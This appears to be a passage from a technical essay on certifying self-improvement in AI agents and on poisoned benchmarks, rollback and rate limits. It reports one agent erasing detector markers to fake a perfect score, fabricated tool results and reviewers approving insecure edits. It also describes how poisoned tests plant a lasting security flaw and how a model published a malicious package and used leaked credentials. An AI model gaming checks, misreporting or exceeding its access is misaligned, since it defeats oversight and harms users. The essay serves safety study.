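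### From proof to evidence

Testing each patch before adoption avoids that delay. The strictest version of this idea is the self-rewriting program that computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program can change any part of its code, but only after proving mathematically that the change is useful. The proof starts from axioms that describe the program's goal, hardware and initial code, and it must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for a different one.

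Nobody knows how to write such proofs for a typical AI agent, whose performance developers can only estimate from noisy tests. An agent that solves 31 of 40 tasks today may solve 29 tomorrow without any change to its code. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, therefore replace the proof with a statistical test. Their system, SGM, budgets the chance of ever adopting a change that does not improve the agent. In the revised version of the paper, the protocol works as follows:

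1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The agent selects one candidate. The system freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The system gives the attempt a number, *k*, and reserves an error level, α<sub>*k*</sub>. This is the chance of a mistaken adoption that it will tolerate on this attempt.
4. The system runs both versions on the same fresh tasks. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for level α<sub>*k*</sub> and both versions still match the frozen copies.
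5. The system records the result and the amount spent, including for attempts that failed or crashed. The agent makes its next proposal from whichever version is now running.

The third step resembles Khan's reservation of money before a paid call, except that SGM never returns what it reserves. A rejected attempt still uses up its share of the budget because it carried a risk of ending in a mistake. Restarting the agent must not reset *k*.

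### Why the budget holds

Let *M*<sub>*k*</sub> be the event that attempt *k* adopts a candidate that is no better than the current version. A valid test keeps the probability of *M*<sub>*k*</sub> at or below α<sub>*k*</sub>, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Suppose the operator chooses levels that add up to at most δ. Then

P(*M*<sub>1</sub> or *M*<sub>2</sub> or …) ≤ P(*M*<sub>1</sub>) + P(*M*<sub>2</sub>) + … ≤ α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ δ.

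The first inequality is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent, so the agent can use all its earlier results to choose its next candidate.

The bound also covers an unlimited number of attempts if the levels shrink quickly enough. One of Wu and colleagues' schedules is

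α<sub>*k*</sub> = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)].

These levels add up to δ, because 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) and all the terms after the first cancel. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the agent ever adopts is a real improvement. If the tests were independent and each used a constant 5% level instead, the chance of adopting at least one useless change could reach 99.4% after 100 useless candidates.

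The theorem doesn't promise any progress. A system that rejected every change would satisfy it perfectly.

### The price of later attempts

Each attempt has a smaller error level than the one before, so it needs stronger evidence. Suppose a candidate's true gain is μ on a score between 0 and 1, and the operator accepts a chance β of missing it. Wu and colleagues show that a simple test needs no more than about

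*n* = (2/μ²) (√ln(1/α<sub>*k*</sub>) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons, each of which runs both versions on one task. The table uses a gain of 0.05, or five percentage points, and an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Attempt | Error level | Total budget spent | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 8,100 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 13,100 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 18,200 |

The error level for the hundredth attempt is 5,000 times as strict as for the first, but the hundredth needs only 2.2 times as much evidence. The size of the gain has a larger effect on how much evidence is needed. Even the first attempt would need about 203,000 comparisons to detect a gain of one percentage point. The last of Hope's 1,522 reviewed attempts would have needed about 23,900 comparisons to detect a five-point gain.

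An operator who plans exactly 100 attempts could instead give each one an equal level of 0.05%. Each would then need about 13,000 comparisons, which raises the number for early attempts and lowers it for late ones.

Wu and colleagues also describe a test that works like a series of bets and can stop early. The system starts with an imaginary $1 and, on each task, bets half its money that the candidate will beat the current version. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The system adopts the candidate as soon as the money reaches 1/α<sub>*k*</sub> dollars. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches that amount is at most α<sub>*k*</sub>. The first attempt needs $40, or 10 wins without a loss. The tenth needs $2,200, or 19 wins, and the hundredth needs $202,000,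 or 31 wins.

A lifetime budget can eventually stop self-improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the tests, the agent will adopt only a finite number of changes if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from one attempt can favor a candidate. They don't estimate when it would stop. The operator could start a new budget each year, but would then lose the lifetime guarantee. With a budget of 5% a year, the bound on the chance of a mistake rises to 50% after ten years.

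### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tested SGM on a small program that estimates the areas under 36 curves. Each proposed edit changed how many slices the program divides a curve into. They ran each rule for adopting edits 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. The screening-only rule compared each candidate with the current version on eight randomly chosen tasks and adopted the candidate if it did better.

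| Rule | Runs with a mistaken adoption | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| SGM | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Screening alone made mistakes in more than three-quarters of the runs, and each of those runs included a change that made the program worse. But its final success rate was less than two percentage points below SGM's, because later changes repaired much of the damage. SGM used almost nine times as many comparisons as screening alone. The separate tests did as well as SGM with slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a lifetime budget over a fixed level for each test. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers, screening alone made no mistakes either, and all three rules that allowed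 changes reached the same success rate.

The lifetime budget did reduce mistakes in a second set of simulations, where many of the proposed changes had no effect. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of SGM's runs included a mistaken adoption, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the separate tests. But nearly all the mistakes SGM avoided were harmless changes. SGM also adopted fewer useful changes, averaging 0.32 per run against 1.30 for the separate tests in a setting where the largest available gain was 0.10. That seems a poor trade unless even a harmless edit causes problems, for example because people have to maintain it.

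Wu and colleagues also used SGM to train an image classifier. On the first attempt, they compared the old and new versions on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the system adopted the change. The second candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better in development, but on fresh draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. The protocol can therefore run on a real learning system, but two attempts are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues no longer count several of their older learning results as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds in their graphs do not support them.

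An independent test suggests that SGM may be too strict for many agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested several adoption rules on language-model agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows. It ran each rule 30 times, with 30 rounds per run. One version of SGM adopted nothing, and another adopted three changes in total. A greedy rule, which adopted any change that scored higher in validation, raised performance by about 24 percentage points on average, although 46% of the changes it adopted brought no improvement.

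The shortage of test data probably explains much of SGM's result. Gao and colleagues had only 200 validation examples for each benchmark. By Wu and colleagues' formula, with that many examples and a lifetime budget of 5%, a gain must be about 32 points to have an 80% chance of being detected on the first attempt.

### What the guarantee assumes

SGM's guarantee applies to one fixed measure of success. If the operator changes the scoring rule partway through, a version that improved the old score may do worse on the new one. It may also do worse if users start asking for different kinds of work, even under the same scoring rule.

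Every attempt also needs fresh test data. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language-model agents keep any prompt change that raised their score on a reused set of 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the agents adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no real gain. ZayxShawn compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports those that look significant. A betting test at a 5% level prevented almost all of these mistakes, but its guarantee covers each decision separately, not the whole run.

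Wu and colleagues drew a new random sample for each test of their image classifier, always from the same pool of 49,968 images. This is valid for measuring accuracy on that pool, but an agent that received enough feedback could get better at those images without getting better at others. Fresh samples also can't help if someone has corrupted the tests.

The agent must not be able to rewrite its verifier, or it could get any patch approved. In SGM, the verifier includes the evaluator, the controls on access to test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the budget. Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite even the part that searches for proofs, if it first proved that the rewrite was useful. SGM does not allow this, so its operators must justify any improvement to the verifier separately.

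*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that also keeps its safeguards out of the agent's reach, and recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

### A higher score is not a safer agent

Even when all these assumptions hold, SGM certifies only that the average score has risen. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. Suppose a patch raises a coding agent's success rate from 70% to 75%, but also makes it delete a customer's database once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that no deletion would occur during the 8,100 comparisons of the first attempt is 44%. If one did occur, it would count as a single failed task, and the hundreds of extra successes would outweigh it. Adopting the patch would be correct by SGM's definition, so it would not count towards the tolerated mistakes.

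The operator could require a separate safety test, but showing that a harm is rare takes many test runs. To be 95% confident that deletions happen less than once in 10,000 tasks, the operator would need about 30,000 runs without a deletion. Blocking or capping the deletion command would be easier.

An update may also be too large a unit for judging safety. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that safety analysis has to separate the lasting changes within each update. SGM tests a patch as a whole, so a higher score would not show whether the patch had completed a harmful combination, such as Muruaga's example of reading confidential documents and sending external email.

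### Medical software that slowly gets worse

The idea of an error budget for changes to AI systems is older than SGM. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied how regulators could let companies update diagnostic software without a new review each time. The US Food and Drug Administration had traditionally approved only locked algorithms, which can't change after approval.

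Feng and colleagues were most concerned about bio-creep, a gradual decline through a series of changes that each seem acceptable. In their simulations, a diagnostic model started with a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it correctly identifies) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) of about 79%. The rules allowed a change to lower one measure by up to five percentage points if it improved the other. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated. Each change was allowed, but every two consecutive changes lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

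Under a policy that compared each candidate only with the last approved version, both measures fell to about 72%. Feng and colleagues' own policy compared each candidate with every earlier approved version and limited the expected number of bad approvals with the same kind of union bound as SGM. Under that policy, both stayed at about 78%. SGM avoids this form of bio-creep by requiring each change to improve a single score instead of allowing small losses.

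Feng and colleagues also recognized that a permanent budget would leave too little for later approvals, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. Their policy limits errors within a moving time window, so budget used earlier eventually becomes available again, much as it does in Google's four-week window. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

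A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that this policy's error control also requires the data to come from the same distribution throughout. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, where the ranking of the models kept changing, the budgeted policy ended with both measures at about 63%, while the original model, left alone, would have ended at 77%. An agent's own edits can cause this kind of shift, for example by attracting users with harder requests.

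### Later systems

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, an agent design from JPMorgan that tries to correct for that effect. SEA builds on SGM's test but subtracts a penalty from the measured gain. The penalty grows with the difference between the old and new versions' results and with an estimate of how strongly edits affect the agent's future work. SEA may reject edits indefinitely, but it saves the best solution it has found to each task, so a rejected edit can leave behind useful work.

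Sengupta uses published statistical methods but does not prove that combining them is safe when an agent generates its own proposals and changes the data it learns from. He also left this test out of SEA's live software-repair trials because it took too long. SEA raised the number of solved problems from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, but those gains don't show whether the error budget works.

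Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, focus on patches that fix some tasks but break others. Wu and colleagues call this framework Safe Harness. Its main rule requires a large enough gain on tasks that the agent used to fail and a small enough change on tasks where it used to succeed. Suppose an agent fails a share *Z* of its tasks. If a patch adds *L* to the overall success rate through the failed tasks and changes performance on the others by at most *D* on average, the total gain is at least

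*L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*.

With *Z* = 40%, *L* = 5 percentage points and *D* = 5 points, the agent gains at least 2 points. Cai and colleagues also subtract an allowance for measurement error and, like SGM, add up the chances of error over successive updates.

This rule puts a ceiling on certified improvement. If the agent already succeeds on 98% of its tasks, a patch can gain at most two points, which is less than the rule's allowance for possible losses when *D* is 5 points. A second rule uses each candidate's measured losses and can certify improvements above that ceiling, but it needs more evidence as the remaining gains shrink.

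In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a language model produced 288 modifications to a coding agent. When the researchers tested them on extra tasks, 26% to 38% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model generated them. Only 2 of the 288 passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks for each group of candidates. One rejected patch had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on previously failed tasks, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 3.8 points, short of the required 5. Later tests supported a gain of at least 5.5 points, so the rule had rejected a useful patch for lack of evidence.

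Gao and colleagues accept more risk in return for more progress. Their system, TRUST, limits the expected share of adopted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of adopting even one. Each adoption loosens the test for later candidates, so a successful agent is less likely to run out of budget. A language model assigns more of the budget to candidates it considers promising. If it misjudges them, the agent may miss improvements, but the limit on bad changes still holds.

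TRUST raised performance by an average of 24.8 percentage points, slightly more than the greedy rule, and only 2.8% of its adopted changes failed to improve performance. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30% of adopted changes to be unacceptable, and a change was unacceptable only if it lowered the score by at least ten points. Five changes that each lowered the score by nine points could therefore lower it by 45 points in total without any counting as an error.

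## Poisoned benchmarks: lasting harm from a single accepted edit

Certificates of improvement depend on tests, which can reward an unsafe change. A self-modifying agent may then adopt that change on strong statistical evidence and pass it on to every later version of itself. Experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and two similar agents show how this can happen.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's mathematical proofs with coding tests. Its system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring versions that score well and have few offspring, though any version can be picked. The parent then writes and tests a modified version of itself. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower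 than its parent.

Keeping weak versions lets the DGM return to ideas that prove useful later. Two ancestors of its best agent scored below their own parents. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed the same, so the gains came from the scaffold.

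The SWE-bench run averaged fewer than six new versions a day over about two weeks, so a quota of seven edits a day, Hope's average, would hardly have slowed it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, and the agents could not edit the code that manages the archive. They found no harmful behavior in the main experiments, but a side experiment produced an agent that cheated.

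### A perfect score after two edits

The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of running the tool. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues had the DGM try to fix this fault. The scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool call. A detector hidden from the agent checked for these, and the system gave each version a score of up to 2.

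Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer detect them.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the developers caught this quickly because the archive records every change. But a quota on edits would not have prevented it, since any quota that permits useful work permits two edits. A statistical test of the score would not have helped either, because the score really did rise.

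The agent could not alter the detector, but it could alter the markers the detector relied on. A rate limit would have the same weakness if its enforcement layer counted actions by reading a log that the agent's own code writes. An edit to the log's format could stop the count without changing the limit, which is another reason to count actions where they take effect.

### Thompson's compiler

The DGM's developers wrote their tests in good faith. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied what happens when someone tampers with the tests.

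The paper's title refers to *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. A compiler turns the source code that people write into a program that a computer can run. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it adds a secret entrance to the login program and makes the same alterations to any new compiler it produces. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who inspects that code will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler will produce another compiler that adds the secret entrance.

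### What poisoned tests did

In Roesner and Kohno's version, the attacker controls only the tests the agent learns from, perhaps by publishing a set that the agent's developers decide to use. The agent starts out clean, and the attacker can't change its code or its model. The poisoned tests reward code that skips a security check. In the main experiments, this was the check that confirms a website's identity before a program exchanges data with it. Without this check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the site and read or alter the data.

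Roesner and Kohno tried this on three agents:

- the DGM, which writes new tools for itself, with one of its prompts changed for the experiment;
- the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which rewrites its own instructions and has three AI reviewers examine each change;
- HyperAgents, a successor to the DGM that also rewrites its instructions.

The researchers took an agent from each run after 4 to 12 rounds of self-modification and gave it ten ordinary programming tasks, three times each. None of the tasks called for skipping the check. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions skipped it anyway.

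| Agent | Model | After poisoned tests | After clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 in both runs | 0 in both runs |
| DGM, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 in both runs | 0 in both runs |
| DGM, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 in both runs | No run reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 in both runs | 0 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 in one run | No run reported |
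| HyperAgents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 in both runs | 0 in both runs |

Seven of the 11 poisoned runs produced agents that skipped the check every time, and the other four produced agents that never skipped it. One of those four had written itself an insecure tool but didn't use it.

The seven contaminated agents also skipped the check in tasks where connecting to a website was only a small part of the job, such as installing a package, while the original agents never did. The contaminated agents skipped it in 101 of 105 solutions when the task description mentioned a secure connection, and in 92 of 105 when only the web address indicated one.

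The attack has limits. The DGM's original prompt calls for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. In early trials, agents with this prompt never wrote the kind of tool the attack needs, so Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt. They believe the original prompt's protection was accidental. Most of the other security flaws they tried at first did not spread reliably. A later one, which lets an attacker forge signed data, appeared in 31% to 90% of solutions, depending on the agent. Every task in their poisoned sets promoted the same flaw, so they don't know whether a few poisoned tasks in a large set would have any effect.

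Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But it resisted the attack in the DGM and not in the other two agents, which suggests that the scaffold matters too. An agent that adapts to its tests is enough to produce these results, even if it doesn't deliberately work against its operators.

### Reviewers that approved the change

SICA's reviewers did not stop the insecure instructions. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed applying them universally, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet, the agent itself called the change a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction remained.

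Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto anything that raised a security issue. In the first round, it approved an insecure change, partly on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. Half of that version's solutions to the ordinary tasks were insecure. In the next round, the reviewer insisted on keeping the check, and all the solutions were safe. A security reviewer can therefore help, but this one considered test scores, which were the source of the problem. A fixed rule against removing the check would apply regardless of the scores.

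### How long the flaw lasted

Roesner and Kohno checked whether the flaw would fade by letting one contaminated agent of each kind modify itself for another four to ten rounds with different tests. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were still insecure afterward.

| Tests used in the extra rounds | DGM, changed prompt | SICA | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
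| Clean tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tests made almost no difference because a program that skips the check still works, so an agent can pass every such test without losing the habit. The general security tests included a task about this check, but its wording often failed to trigger the insecure behavior. The contaminated agent therefore passed that task about half the time, which put little pressure on it to change.

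Only the tests designed with knowledge of the flaw worked, and even they did not fully remove it from two of the agents. The DGM wrote a safe tool but kept the insecure one. SICA limited its bad instruction to certain cases, and only HyperAgents deleted the instruction completely.

These agents kept their flaw because nothing removed it, whereas Thompson's compiler copied its flaw into each new version. The agents' flaw is also easier to find than the compiler's, because it remains visible in their tools or instructions. Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary code analysis to detect this flaw, though an attacker might choose a subtler one.

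### One edit and 500 outputs

Suppose an agent writes 50 programs a day that connect to websites, and it adopts an edit that makes all of them insecure. If its operators notice after ten days, one edit has affected 500 outputs. In general, if the agent produces *m* outputs a day, a share *q* of them have the flaw, and the operators take *T* days to notice, the number of faulty outputs is

*qmT*.

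The quota on edits doesn't appear in this formula, so the total is 500 whether the agent may make one edit a day or seven. A lower quota may make faulty edits rarer, but it doesn't reduce the damage from one that gets through.

The bound on harm fails here because the harm from a single edit has no known maximum. The harm can also multiply. If four other programs use each of the 500 outputs as a component, another 2,000 programs are at risk.

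Caps on the agent's other actions offer little protection. Insecure code costs no more to write than secure code, so the change would not trigger a spend cap. Halving the number of programs the agent may write would halve both the faulty outputs and the useful work.

Removing the edit might take a few minutes, but the 500 programs would still be insecure. At 20 minutes each, finding and repairing them would take about 167 hours.

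### One upload and 15 machines

A single permitted action can also do harm without any self-modification. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software.

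Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Any cap on uploads that allowed even one would have allowed this. A budget of 1,000 actions would have prevented it, but only by luck. The model needed about 1,400 actions to publish the package because it had trouble registering an account. It had reached the internet by action 30 and chosen its plan by about action 70, so it could have published much sooner if registration had been easier. A time limit did prevent further harm, since the session ended while the model was preparing another malicious package.

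PyPI removed the package within an hour, which prevented new installations. The 500 insecure programs would be harder to withdraw, because they might be in hundreds of projects with different owners. The upload also left the model's scaffold unchanged, whereas a contaminated agent carries its flaw into every later task.

### Time to inspect

Supporters of quotas can reply that slower change gives people time to inspect each edit and roll back the bad ones. Their concern is reasonable. *Hyperagents* (2026), the paper that introduced that system, covers the potential for such systems to evolve faster than humans can oversee them in its safety discussion. The DGM's missing markers also show that people can catch a bad edit when they have a record of every change.

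A rate limit helps only if someone uses the extra time to examine the agent's edits. Suppose an operator's staff can examine three edits a day, but the agent adopts seven. Four edits a day go unread, and a quota of three would let the staff examine every edit. If nobody examines the edits, the same quota only delays a fault.

It also matters whether an edit is inspected before it takes effect. A quota of one edit a day lets each edit affect the agent's work immediately, whereas a waiting period leaves time to inspect it first. Programmers have debated a similar wait for software packages, in which developers don't install a new version until it has been public for some time. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten attacks carried out through software packages. Eight had an attack window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked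 most of them.

*On dependency cooldowns* (2025) doubts that waiting is so effective and objects that it also delays bug fixes and security patches. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, adds that waiting doesn't protect against code that is insecure by accident.

A contaminated self-edit is more like Datadog's example than Woodruff's. Waiting works for public packages because security companies and other users can discover an attack in the meantime. Nobody else runs an agent's private edit, so a week's delay would help only if the operators spent it looking for flaws.

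One way to use the delay is a canary release, in which a new version handles a small share of the work before it replaces the old one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines canary releases with tests on fresh tasks and mandatory checks that a high score can't override. If the insecure version had handled only 5% of the work for ten days, it would have produced 25 faulty programs instead of 500.

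The operators would still have to check those 25 programs for security flaws, because the programs would appear to work normally. Lonkar also proposes comparing each new version's protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version. This could catch the flaw if those abilities included secure coding and the operators' tests triggered the insecure behavior. Lonkar has not tried the proposal on a real agent.

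### When rollback works

If the system keeps every version and its operators have a test that reliably detects the flaw, they can find a bad edit quickly even when the agent changes often. They test the version in the middle of the sequence, discard the half that can't contain the edit, and repeat. With 70 edits over ten days, they would need at most seven tests. Slowing the agent to ten edits in that time would save only three tests.

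The operators also need a clean version to return to. In one SICA run, the insecure instruction appeared in the first round, so only the original agent was clean. The operators would have to replace the tests as well. Three combinations of agent and model became contaminated in both of their poisoned runs, so an agent restarted with the same tests would probably develop the flaw again.

Restoring the agent doesn't repair what it has already produced. Chen, Feng and colleagues surveyed 683 papers (*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026) and found little evidence on repairing whatever was derived from a bad update, or on whether the fault returns when the agent starts modifying itself again. They also warn that an unsafe update can lie dormant until a task triggers it, so a period without visible harm doesn't show that the agent is safe.

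Many systems may not be able to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns that restoring an earlier state can do new harm. For example, a restored agent may repeat a payment if it has no record of making it.

Wei, Guan and colleagues point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) that rollback covers only the effects that a system's recovery process can reach. They therefore recommend separate authorization and spending limits for actions with serious consequences. These limits can reduce the harm an agent does before anyone finds the bad edit. For outputs such as code, operators can also record which version of the agent produced each one, so that they know which 500 programs to repair after restoring the agent.
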